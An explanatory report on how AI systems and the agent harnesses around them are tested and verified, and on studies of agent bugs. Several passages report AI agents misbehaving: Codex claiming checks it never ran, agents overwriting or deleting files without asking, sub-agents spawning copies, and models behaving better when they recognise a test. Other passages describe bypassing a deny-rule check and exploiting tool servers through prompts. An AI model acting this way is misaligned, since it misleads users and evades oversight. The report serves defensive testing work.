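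Error-causing inputs raised coverage, but harmless typos usually raised it almost as much. With a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage of Llama 2 rose from 37.1% to 41.7% when the researchers added the error-causing inputs from one attack. Without the typos for comparison, coverage would have appeared to work. Another criterion counts neurons whose outputs go outside the range seen in training. For models of the same general type as Llama, error-causing inputs raised this measure by 22.1 percentage points and harmless typos raised it by 21.6. Across all 33 combinations of criterion and model type, the average difference was about 0.3 points. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so they are probably real, but a tester could hardly use them.

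The coverage criteria were better at measuring variety in the inputs. Coverage behaved as expected in 26 of 33 cases when Ren and colleagues varied how widely the inputs were spread, and in 30 of 33 when they varied the balance of categories. Searches guided by coverage found slightly more failing inputs, though they report the gain as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another.

The score for NLC, one of the newer criteria, fell when error-causing inputs were added. NLC measures how much neurons' outputs vary across a test suite, separately and together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with an example of a single neuron. Two tests that produce outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite is no less effective.

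NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the ±5 tests run first, all four count and the score is 62.5, but if the ±10 tests run first, the other two are ignored and the score stays at 100. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide that a suite is complete.

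*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports significant differences in neuron coverage between normal and malicious queries. These differences could help a company detect attempts to get around a model's safety training, but they don't measure how much of the model's behavior the tests have examined.

### Checking one output against another

Coverage helps a tester choose inputs, but the tester also has to judge the outputs, often without knowing the right answer. Metamorphic testing does this by checking whether the outputs for several inputs are related as they should be. For example, someone who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check whether a program gives the same value for 0.7 and π − 0.7, because sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) for every *x*. If the values differ by more than a rounding error, the program has a fault.

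The driving network that turned into the guardrail broke a similar relation. Darkening a photo slightly doesn't move the road. So if *f*(*x*) is the steering angle for an image *x*, and *d*(*x*) is a slightly darker copy, then for some small tolerance ε,

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*d*(*x*))| ≤ ε

Nobody has to work out the correct angle to see that a left turn and a right turn violate this.

The same idea could help test an agent that tidies folders. Suppose a folder contains a report, a budget and a temporary log, and the agent deletes only the log. The tester restores the folder, adds an unrelated holiday photo and runs the agent again, and this time it deletes both the log and the budget. Adding the photo is no reason to treat the budget differently, so the tester knows that at least one run was wrong, even without knowing whether the user needed the budget. Because a language model's output is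 partly random, the tester should repeat both versions many times. If the agent deletes the budget in 1 run out of 100 without the photo and 30 out of 100 with it, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

This test catches only inconsistent mistakes, so an agent that deletes every file in the original folder passes, and so does one that deletes nothing. Testers can add more relations, but they have to know the task well enough to say when each one applies. For example, a car might have good reason to drive differently when a road image is dark enough to look like night. Each comparison also covers only the inputs in it.

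### Choosing tests after retraining

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to check whether it broke anything. Large software projects often have too many tests to run after every change, so some tools select only the tests that depend on the changed code. If a tool tracks these dependencies correctly, the tests it skips should give the same results as before.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, studied updates that replace a network with a retrained version. They used a simulated two-armed robot that puts a peg in a hole. Four networks control it in turn, one each for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. The researchers trained four versions of each network, which differed only in their random seeds, and made 48 updates, each swapping a single network. They judged each update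 by running the robot from the same 100 starting positions with the old and new networks.

Selecting tests by changed files did not work. The training code was identical for every version, so a tool that checked source code would select no tests and miss every regression. A tool that checked the weight file would select every test, because that file changed with every update.

The swaps had very different effects. One version of the reaching network succeeded 88% of the time when it controlled the robot alone, while none of the other 15 networks exceeded 32%. Putting this version into a robot that lacked it raised the robot's success rate by 46 to 55 percentage points, and replacing it lowered the rate by 31 to 59 points. The gains and losses canceled out across all swaps of the reaching network, so anyone looking only at the average would have concluded that the swaps made no difference.

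Qin and colleagues used these solo scores to decide when a full test was necessary. If the old and new networks' solo scores differed by at least 10 points, their method used that difference to accept or reject the update. Otherwise it ran the full test. It needed the full test for 24 of the 48 updates and reached the correct verdict on 39 of the 48 (81.25%). Running the full test every time gave the correct verdict on 36 (75%).

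The full test did worse than the selective one because of how the researchers defined a regression. The reference verdict counted an update as a regression unless it improved the success rate, but the full test accepted drops of less than 5 points. Twelve updates were regressions under the first rule but acceptable under the second. The three-update difference between the methods could also easily be chance (*p* = 0.25), and with only 30 starting positions the full test did better, 85% to 75%. The more important result for safety is that the selective method accepted 9 of the 24 updates that counted as regressions.

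The main results come from a single simulated task. On five of the six tasks the researchers first tried, the networks either always succeeded alone or never did, which left nothing useful to compare. Training each version from scratch may also produce larger differences than the small updates developers often make.

Even a full retest uses only a sample of starting positions, so a different sample can change the result when a score is close to the limit. Alenezi calls a check statistically sound at level δ if its chance of accepting an unacceptable version is at most δ. That bound applies to a single check, and the chance of accepting at least one unacceptable version can grow as checks are repeated. For example, if δ is 5% and a team plans to keep retraining until a version passes, 20 unacceptable versions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, would give a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about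 64%, chance that at least one passes.

### Proofs about small regions

Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a range, which sampling can't do. For networks, the usual property is local robustness, which requires that changing each number in a given input *x* by at most ε never changes the network's answer. For an image of a stop sign, a proof might cover every way of making each pixel up to 1% lighter or darker, including the combination an attacker would choose.

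Suppose a tiny network takes one number, *x*, and brakes a car when its output, *y*, is positive:

*a* = max(0, 2*x* − 1)
*b* = max(0, *x* − 1)
*y* = *a* − 3*b*

If *x* = 1 and ε = 0.1, the input can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1. Over this range *a* is at least 0.8 and *b* is at most 0.1, so *y* is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The car therefore brakes for every input in the range.

With ε = 0.4, the same method gives *a* ≥ 0.2 and *b* ≤ 0.4, so it shows only that *y* ≥ −1, which isn't enough to prove that the car brakes. This bound is too low because it combines the lowest *a*, at *x* = 0.6, with the highest *b*, at *x* = 1.4, and *x* can't be both. A verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the range at *x* = 1, where the second unit switches on. When *x* ≤ 1, *b* is zero and *y* = 2*x* − 1, which is at least 0.2. When *x* > 1, *y* = 2 − *x*, which is at least 0.6. So the car brakes throughout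 the wider range.

The computation needed for splitting grows quickly, because each extra unit can double the number of on-off patterns to check. In 2017, researchers proved that exact verification of networks like this is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large examples. They tried their verifier on networks of 300 units from a prototype system for preventing midair collisions. Tools have improved greatly since then, and teams compare them at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The networks there mostly have thousands to millions of weights, whereas the largest openly released language models have hundreds of billions or more.

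Verification faces obstacles besides size. Local robustness assumes that a small change to the input shouldn't matter, which is reasonable for a slight change in pixels but not for every change in text. If a user changes one character in the name of the folder to delete, the agent should act differently. A proof of local robustness also doesn't establish that the original answer was right. A verifier can't check that an agent deletes only the files a user no longer needs, because that task has no exact specification.

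### When a model can recognize the test

Without such proofs, developers of language models rely heavily on behavioral evaluation, which assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. That assumption is usually safe for conventional code. A subtraction function, for example, gives the same answer whether a test or a customer calls it. One exception was the software in some Volkswagen diesel cars, which detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only then. But people had to write that software, and a reviewer with access to the code could have found it.

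Training can produce a similar difference in a language model without anyone intending it. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as an invented company or a suspiciously convenient chance to break a rule. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize from such clues that it is probably being tested.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, encountered this problem in work with OpenAI published in September 2025. The two organizations trained OpenAI models, including o3, to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness made covert actions less common. The researchers couldn't rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

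Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files in 10% of ordinary sessions but never does so when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of tests, the measured failure rate is 0.2 × 10%, or 2%. Further training could then lower the measured rate to 1% either by halving the real failure rate or by raising the share of tests the agent recognizes to 90%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise, but it wouldn't show which of these changes had occurred.

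Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real requests in a copy of the user's environment. They can also search the model's reasoning for mentions of testing, although a model may respond to signs that it is being tested without mentioning them. If the model deletes files it shouldn't during a test, developers can investigate that failure whether or not the model recognized the test. If it doesn't, they still have to find out whether it would behave the same way with a real user's files.

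## How much of an AI product is conventional code, and how much that code decides

A model can reach a user's files only through conventional code. AI products contain a lot of this code, but the number of lines is a poor measure of how much of a product's behavior the code determines.

### Counting the lines

Drawing on years of maintaining machine-learning systems at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues wrote in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that only a tiny fraction of the code in many such systems does any learning or prediction. A mature system, they wrote, might end up with at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. They offered these percentages as a rough possibility and gave no count, though people often repeat them as a measurement. They also noted that lines of configuration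 can far outnumber lines of ordinary code, so the share depends on whether settings count as code.

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code, which let outsiders see how much code the product contains. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a routine update included an internal debugging file that exposed about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic confirmed the leak to Nolan (2026).

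Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyzed this code in *Dive into Claude Code* and found a simple loop at its center, like the one in the folder example. Most of the code is in the systems around the loop. One system checks whether each action is permitted, another shortens the conversation when it gets too long for the model, and a third saves sessions to disk so users can return to them.

Liu and colleagues repeat an estimate that 1.6% of Claude Code's 512,000 lines, or about 8,000, are "AI decision logic" and the other 98.4% are infrastructure. The estimate comes from community analysis, which they rank as the weakest of their three grades of evidence. *Mapping Claude Code*, a blog post by James' Growth Diary, puts the share of the same code that calls the model at about 5%, or 25,000 lines. The two analyses probably drew the line between AI code and infrastructure differently.

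Neither percentage measures how much the model contributes, because both are based on lines of code and the model's weights, which run on Anthropic's servers, contain none. Ozaki, another blogger, points out that the same harness would fail with a weaker model.

The 98.4% figure also includes a lot of code with little bearing on safety. James' Growth Diary counts about 30% of the code as handling user interaction, including screens and keyboard shortcuts. A broken progress bar won't delete anyone's files, but a fault in the window that asks for permission could show the user the wrong command.

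### Code that networks have replaced

In version 12 of its driving software, Tesla replaced over 300,000 lines of C++ code for driving on city streets with a single network trained on millions of video clips, according to release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. At an earlier demonstration covered by InsideEVs, Elon Musk said that version 11 had explicit code for roundabouts and version 12 had none. Highway driving took longer, and Tesla switched to a fully end-to-end network only at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

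These are Tesla's own figures, and they don't show how much conventional code remained. Some code must still pass camera images to the network and carry its output to the steering and brakes.

The car also made a small mistake in the demonstration when it slowed for a stop sign without halting and drove over the painted marker. Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla engineer, said that only 0.5% of human drivers stop at stop signs. A network trained on human driving could easily learn to roll through them too. A rule to come to a complete stop is easy to code, and a unit test can check that the code commands a speed of zero. If the behavior is learned, engineers have to measure it by running the network on many intersections. They could add a coded rule outside the network, but it would apply only after the sign had been recognized, and that recognition would itself depend on a network.

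Karpathy, who coined the term "Software 2.0", had a similar experience with a much smaller program. According to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy built an app to turn a photo of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. He later found that one request to Google's Gemini returned the menu with the pictures added, and concluded that his app "shouldn't exist".

In both cases the network took over work that is hard to specify, such as how to enter a roundabout or what a dish looks like. Much of Claude Code's harness does other work, such as opening files, running commands and rejecting requests. A better model would still need that code, because it has no other way to reach the disk. So networks can replace a lot of a product's code while the code that limits their actions stays or even grows.

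### One delete command

Suppose Claude Code's model generates the shell command `rm` to delete a budget file in the project folder. The outcome depends on which of several permission modes the user has chosen.

In the default mode, the harness prompts the user for approval. In acceptEdits mode, it deletes the file at once, because this mode automatically approves `rm` inside the working folder. In auto mode, a second model evaluates the request. If the user has banned all shell commands, the harness leaves the shell out of the list of tools it gives the model, and it would block the request even if the model made one. The ban holds even if another rule specifically allows the command, because deny rules always take priority.

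These cases all use the same weights and request and differ only in the code and its settings, but the model, not the code, picked the budget file.

After a refusal, the harness sends the reason back to the model, which can then try something else. The alternative may not be safer, although Liu and colleagues describe this process as steering the model toward a safer one. For example, if a rule blocks only `rm`, the model might write a short script that deletes the same file. A sandbox is a stronger limit because it restricts which files and network connections a command can reach, however the command is written. In Claude Code, sandboxing is optional.

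### The same model with two harnesses

The clearest measurements of what a harness contributes come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

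ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. Scores in the two harnesses differed by about 36 points at maximum effort and about 45 at high effort. The harness also mattered more than the reasoning setting, since Astra scored higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

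OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning, and summarizing old messages instead of dropping them, raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

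Strands Agents claims an even larger jump for Anthropic's Opus 5, from 30.16% without the Strands Agents harness to 99.95% with it. This is a developer's claim about its own product, and the two scores may not come from the same games.

Both the model's weights and the harness code contributed substantially to Astra's score of 99.9%. Many people compared that score with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that this mixes two different tests, and admits that TNW's own coverage made the same mistake. But its headline overstates the harness's role. With the Standard harness for both, Astra, the newer model, scored 54.9 points higher, and changing the harness added another 37.2.

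Unit tests would not have revealed the problem with the Standard harness, because ARC Prize designed it to be minimal and it worked as intended. The same loss of memory can come from an ordinary bug. Willison (2026) singles out one in Claude Code that cleared the model's earlier thinking on every turn in the spring of 2026. A test could catch this bug by resuming an idle session, taking two turns and checking that the thinking from the first is still there for the second.

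### Does the harness change safety too?

ARC-AGI-3 measures skill at games. A comparable safety test would give one model the same risky tasks in two harnesses and count the harmful actions in each. The closest published figures for Claude Code don't make this comparison.

Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that sandboxing reduced the number of permission prompts by 84%. Users approve about 93% of prompts, which suggests that many approve from habit. Sandboxing could well improve safety because it limits the damage when they do. But the drop in prompts only shows that the harness interrupts people less often, which would also happen if it allowed every action without asking.

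OpenAI said GPT-5.6's deletions happened most often when the agent had full access and no sandbox. This is only weak evidence about actual harm, because the company published no rates and people who turn on full access may also give the agent riskier work.

A limit in Claude Code's permission checks shows more directly how a few lines of code can affect safety. A shell command can chain many smaller commands, and the harness normally checks each one against the user's deny rules. Security researchers found that when a chain had more than 50 parts, the harness skipped these checks and showed the user a single general approval prompt instead. Suppose a user has banned a command that uploads files. The harness would refuse a 50-part chain containing that command, but if the model added one harmless part, the user would get a prompt, and users usually approve prompts.

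Liu and colleagues write that a manipulated model can't override the harness's checks, because the checks run in separate code. This case doesn't strictly contradict them, but if the harness skips a check, the model doesn't need to override it.

Testing commands with 50 and 51 parts would expose the gap, just as tests at 50 and 51 catch a wrong speed limit. But the developers had added the cutoff deliberately, because checking very long chains froze the screen. A test based on their design would have confirmed that the cutoff worked. To find the problem, a tester would have to start from the promise that deny rules always take precedence and look for a command that breaks it. Researchers have reported other harness faults, including some that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project.

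### Rules, instructions and learned checks

The argument for testing the harness is weakest where the harness isn't conventional code. Dubach summarizes Karpathy's more recent view that prompts are now a kind of program that the language model interprets. Claude Code contains many such programs. Its system prompt tells the model how to behave, and its skill files give instructions for particular kinds of work. Crosley, a developer who maintains a guide to the tool, found that it coordinates teams of agents through instructions in the system prompt, with no dedicated code. Someone counting lines could easily classify all this text as infrastructure, although its effect depends on the model's weights.

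A user who wants to prevent deletions outside the project folder can write "Never delete anything outside this folder" in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. The harness puts the file's text into the conversation as a user message. A unit test can check that the text arrives intact, but not whether the model will follow it. Liu and colleagues call compliance with these instructions "probabilistic", so testers would have to measure it over many trials and repeat the measurements for each new model.

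The user could instead set up a sandbox that blocks changes outside the folder. The block then applies whatever the model outputs. A tester can try an ordinary path, a path that climbs out of the folder and a link that points elsewhere, and the results still hold when Anthropic releases a new model. Liu and colleagues suggest going further and formally proving that commands can't escape the sandbox and that deny rules always take precedence, a kind of proof that isn't possible for the sentence in CLAUDE.md.

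A fixed rule can still miss a case, as the 50-part cutoff did, and an instruction can express things no rule could, such as keeping any file the user might want later. The two work best together because the instruction makes bad requests rarer and the rule limits the damage from those that remain.

Claude Code's auto mode falls between the two. When simpler checks don't settle a request, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Crosley) reads the conversation and the proposed action, then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Conventional code carries out the decision, so a unit test can supply a fake "block" and confirm that the command doesn't run. Another test can check what happens if the model crashes or takes too long. Behavioral evaluation is needed to check whether the model blocks the right commands.

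The classifier could still reduce the risk considerably. Suppose the main model requests a harmful deletion in 1 session out of 1,000, and the classifier misses 10% of harmful deletions. If their mistakes are independent, a harmful deletion gets through in 1 session out of 10,000. But the two models come from the same company and may share training data and weaknesses, so a misleading file name that fools the main model may fool the classifier too. In the worst case, the classifier misses every harmful request and the rate stays at 1 in 1,000. Testing the two models separately can't show which rate is closer to the truth.

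Learned checks therefore weaken the case for relying on code tests, though mostly in auto mode. Even there, deny rules and the sandbox apply regardless of the classifier's output. The share of the harness's protection that code tests can verify depends largely on which of these layers a user has turned on.

### Code that models write

Models increasingly write the conventional code as well. In *When AI Builds Itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which discusses an earlier claim of this kind, asks Anthropic to explain how it measures the share and what it includes. A percentage of merged code also doesn't show who wrote the most critical parts, such as the permission checks.

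Reviewers can still read code written by a model, and unit tests can still run it. If models let a company produce more code, the company has more to test and fewer people who know each part because they wrote it. Liu and colleagues cite an audit of 304,000 commits (saved sets of changes) written by AI tools. About a quarter of the issues these tools introduced were still in the latest version of the code, and security issues were more likely than others to remain.

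In Karpathy's menu app, a coding agent linked each customer's payment account to their Google account by matching email addresses. This failed when a customer used a different address for each account. A unit test with two different addresses would have caught the mistake in seconds.

But someone has to think of that test. If the same agent writes both the code and the tests, it may make the same mistake in both. It may give every test customer a single address, so the tests will pass even though the code is wrong. A person who knows that customers often have two addresses can add the missing case without reading the agent's code.

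## Studies of bug reports and code scans in agent software

Users of agent software run into many cases that its testers missed, and they often report them on GitHub, a website where developers share code and keep public lists of known problems, called issue trackers. Researchers have sorted thousands of these reports by cause, and others have scanned the code itself. Ordinary programming mistakes are common in the code around models, but it is much harder to tell from these studies how much of the danger comes from those mistakes.

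### From 32,373 reports to 255

In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a bug agent-reactive if it appears only when the model gives a particular response and the harness handles that response badly. To count such bugs, they collected every issue opened in four projects up to April 2026. Two are the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI. The other two, LangChain and CrewAI, are frameworks that supply ready-made harness code to developers building their own agents.

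The researchers started with 32,373 issues. Keyword filters removed feature requests and questions, leaving 18,161 bug reports. They then removed bugs that occur before any call to the model, such as failed installations, leaving 11,288. A last filter kept the 3,037 reports with enough discussion to analyze. Two of the researchers each spent about 150 hours sorting these by hand. They found that 255 (8.4%) depended on a specific model response and the other 2,782 did not.

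Removing reports of failed installations, which can't be agent-reactive, raises the agent-reactive share. If the 8.4% rate held for all 11,288 reports that involve a model call, agent-reactive bugs would make up about 5% of the 18,161 bug reports. The discussion filter could distort the figure in either direction, because confusing bugs may attract extra comments and unnoticed bugs attract none. It also kept only about 10% of the remaining LangChain reports but 44% of the CrewAI ones.

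Tests would not have found all of the 2,782, which include network failures. A test can simulate a dropped connection and check that the agent recovers, but it can't keep a company's servers running. Tests could also find some of the 255.

### An omitted argument

In CrewAI, one agent can question another through a tool called `ask_question`, which needs the name of a coworker. In one report, the model called the tool without giving a name. The harness set the name to `None`, Python's value for "nothing", and ran the tool anyway. The tool then tried to check how the name began, which Python can't do with `None`. The user saw only the message "'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'".

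The model made a mistake here, but a unit test could have exposed the harness's part in it. The test would call the tool without a coworker argument and check that the harness rejects the call and reports what is missing. Such a test doesn't need a model and gives the same result every time. Developers often fix these bugs by validating the arguments before the tool runs. Gemini CLI's developers, for example, fixed a crash in the file-reading tool by rejecting any call with an undefined path.

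Another Gemini CLI bug could have done more damage. The model wrote a commit message, which describes a change to the code, and put backticks around some of the words, as programmers do when they mention code. The harness passed the message to a Unix shell, which runs text between backticks as a command. In the reported case, the words in backticks just disappeared from the message. But if the message had said that the program no longer runs `rm -r build`, the shell could have deleted the `build` folder, even though the model had done nothing wrong. A unit test using a message with one pair of backticks would catch the bug.

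Chen and colleagues suggest saving the model response that triggered a bug and replaying it in tests, so that developers can check a fix without waiting for the model to repeat that response. A replay doesn't show how often the model will produce the response.

### An ignored handoff

A main agent in Codex can create a sub-agent to do part of a job. In one report, the harness gave the sub-agent a copy of the main agent's conversation, followed by a handoff message telling it to treat the next user message as its own task. The sub-agent's model did not follow this message. It continued the copied conversation as if it were still the main agent and tried to create its own sub-agents, which could do the same.

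The harness could pass all its unit tests in this case, because the copy is complete, the handoff message is there, and the command for creating a sub-agent works. The model could also do well in an instruction-following evaluation, unless the evaluation included a long conversation in which the model had been giving the orders. A tester would probably have to run the real model in the real harness many times to find the fault.

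A small change in the model can also greatly change the outcome. Suppose each sub-agent has a probability *p* of ignoring the handoff, independently of the others, and creates *k* more sub-agents when it does. Each sub-agent then creates an average of *pk* new ones. If *p* is 20% and *k* is 4, that average is 0.8, and a chain that starts with one sub-agent will contain an average of 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5, before it ends. If a new version of the model raises *p* to 30% while the code stays the same, the average becomes 1.2 and the chain may never end.

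Programmers can still limit the harm with a short rule that sub-agents can't create other sub-agents. A unit test can check the rule using a fake model that always outputs a request for another sub-agent. Gemini CLI's developers added a similar guard against infinite loops. The sub-agent rule would stop the runaway process, but the sub-agent might still do something other than its task.

### Silent errors and disputed repairs

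Silent errors were the most common symptom of agent-reactive bugs. In 108 of the 255 cases, the agent seemed to work normally but produced a wrong result. The rest were 71 crashes, 34 cases in which an error message replaced the normal output, 33 loops in which the agent kept retrying nearly the same action, and 9 hangs.

In one silent error, Codex reported that it had started a program, opened the browser's developer tools and looked at a network request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls. Because the report read like an account of a successful check, the user had to compare it with the log to find out that no check had taken place.

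| What the model did | Bugs | Silent errors | Harness fixes merged | Developers attributed it to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored task instructions | 67 | 54 | 11 | 22 |
| Gave a tool an unexpected value | 62 | 9 | 22 | 5 |
| Answered in the wrong format | 49 | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| Took a valid action that the harness couldn't manage | 23 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Made a false statement about its work or surroundings | 20 | 18 | 1 | 5 |
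| Returned nothing | 12 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Built up too long a conversation | 11 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Used a tool or argument name that doesn't exist | 11 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 255 | 108 | 62 | 39 |

Ignored instructions and false statements account for 87 of the bugs, and 72 of these were silent. The model's output in these cases is usually well formed, so it passes format checks. In most of the other 168 bugs, the model's response broke a rule the harness relied on, or the harness mishandled a valid action. Tests could replay many of these responses, though 36 of the 168 bugs were silent and so harder to judge. If tests could catch all 168, the remaining 87 would be about 3% of the 3,037 reports. This calculation is optimistic, and Chen and colleagues do not make it.

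The harness's design also affects what the user sees when a model gives a tool an unexpected value. In LangChain, 11 of the 12 cases ended in a crash, because LangChain often passes Python's error straight through. Gemini CLI often returns the error to the model so that it can try again, and 13 of its 29 cases became retry loops. A crash might be safer than a retry loop if the agent has permission to delete files.

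Developers merged a change to the harness for 62 of the 255 bugs and attributed 39 to the model. They discussed another 116 without settling where to make the fix, and they didn't respond to the other 38. Users were more inclined to repair the harness and submitted code changes for 114 of the bugs, but developers had merged only 43 of these.

In one of the disputes, a user complained that Codex had overwritten changes to a file without asking, and suggested that the harness record each file's version and check it before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level." A version check is easy to test by changing a file after the agent has read it and confirming that the harness refuses the agent's edit. But after a refusal, the model would still have to combine its changes with the user's.

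### Bugs in agent frameworks

Many bugs in agent frameworks are of kinds common in other software, and most of the frameworks' code is unrelated to odd responses from a model. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) sorted 409 fixed bugs in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents by cause. About 52% were general programming faults, such as a case the programmer forgot or a wrong variable. Another 22% were specific to agents, 12% were errors in the documentation, 11% came from other software or the computer's setup, and 3% were users' mistakes.

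Ordinary tests could catch some of the agent-specific bugs too. In SmolAgents, a prompt told a managing agent to give its team instructions in an argument called `request`, but the code expected `task`, so the agent couldn't delegate. A test can compare the two names without running a model. In AutoGen, a Gemini model responded only to the last of several system messages, so the developers merged the messages into one. A unit test can confirm that the merge works, but someone first had to discover how Gemini behaved.

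In 14 of the 409 bugs, the framework silently ignored a setting the user had chosen. One LangChain user asked for four GPUs, but the program ran everything on the CPU, which only made it slower. If a framework similarly ignored a permission setting, the user would believe a limit was in place when it wasn't. A unit test can change a setting and check that the new value reaches the code that uses it.

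Of the 409 fixes in the study, 181 (44%) came with a test, or 51% excluding the 54 documentation bugs. This is the closest figure to the share of bugs that ordinary tests could have found, which the study doesn't report. It suggests that perhaps half of the code bugs were testable once someone understood them. The true share could be higher, because developers often skip tests they could have written, or lower, because a fix can come with a test that would have passed on the old code. Writing a test for a known bug is also much easier than thinking of that test beforehand.

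Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids this last problem. They looked for the faults behind 35 of the bugs in the other frameworks, which different teams had written, and found 16 of them in at least one. Eleven of the faults they found had not been reported before, and the researchers exposed these with short test programs adapted from the code that had reproduced the original bugs. Maintainers or other contributors acknowledged all 11 reports, although maintainers treated four as limits of the design or offered another solution. The researchers had favored bugs in features that the frameworks share, so the proportion is probably lower for bugs in general.

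These results apply only to faults in framework code. The researchers excluded cases in which the code worked as intended but the agent still failed, so the 52% figure doesn't measure what share of all agent failures comes from programming mistakes.

Studies of similar software also disagree widely about symptoms. In *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,669 bug reports from five frameworks, four of which Zhang and colleagues also studied, and analyzed a sample of 1,000 in more detail. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) studied agents built with such frameworks, labeling 1,268 posts and code snippets, most from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

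| Study | Material | What counts as a crash | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 409 fixed bugs in frameworks | Any exception, Python's signal that something went wrong | 54% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1,000 bug reports on frameworks | The program fails to start, stops or can't do its main job | 5.5% |
| Islam and colleagues | Stack Overflow posts on agents | An error stops the program | 61% |
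| Islam and colleagues | GitHub issues and fixes for agents | An error stops the program | 47% |
| Chen and colleagues | 255 agent-reactive bugs | The session ends or can't continue | 28% |

The gap between 54% and 5.5% probably comes more from definitions and selection than from the frameworks, which are largely the same. Zhu and colleagues classified 76% of their sample as "incorrect functionality", a category broad enough to include many errors that the other study would count as crashes. They conclude that tests that look only for crashes would miss most bugs in these frameworks. That may well be true, but the figure behind it depends on how they separated crashes from incorrect functionality.

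Their list of causes is more useful to a tester. Wrong settings caused 18.9% of the sampled bugs, and misused or incompatible programming interfaces caused 25.6%. Another 9.4% arose when the framework couldn't parse the model's output. Integration tests can cover many of the interface problems, and feeding a parser malformed text is a routine unit test. Logic errors were the largest group in the agents that Islam and colleagues studied, making up 23% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 30% of those on GitHub. Conflicts between library versions were also common, and developers can prevent some of them with a tool that fixes each library's version.

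### Scanning the code of tool servers

Researchers can examine code directly instead of depending on users' reports. Several teams have done this with servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that lets an agent take actions such as reading a file or querying a database.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used static analysis to examine the security and maintainability of 1,899 MCP servers. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) describes it as the first large study of its kind.

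Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, scanned 39,884 code repositories using taint analysis, a form of static analysis. The scanner treats every argument that comes from the model as untrusted and follows it through the code. It raises an alert if the argument can reach a dangerous operation without passing a check. For example, a tool meant to read files in a project folder might not reject paths that lead outside it. Someone who can influence the agent's prompt may then be able to make the agent read private files. The researchers looked for this fault and two others, one that lets an argument run unintended commands and one that lets it send requests to the wrong address.

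An alert shows only that the code allows such a path, so the researchers ran the suspect servers with a real agent to see whether a prompt could lead it to trigger the fault. They confirmed 106 previously unreported vulnerabilities. One was in Bytebot, a popular agent for controlling a computer, whose file-writing tool inserted the file's path into an administrator command without checking it. A unit test with a strange file name could have caught this, just as a test with backticks in a note would have caught the Gemini CLI bug.

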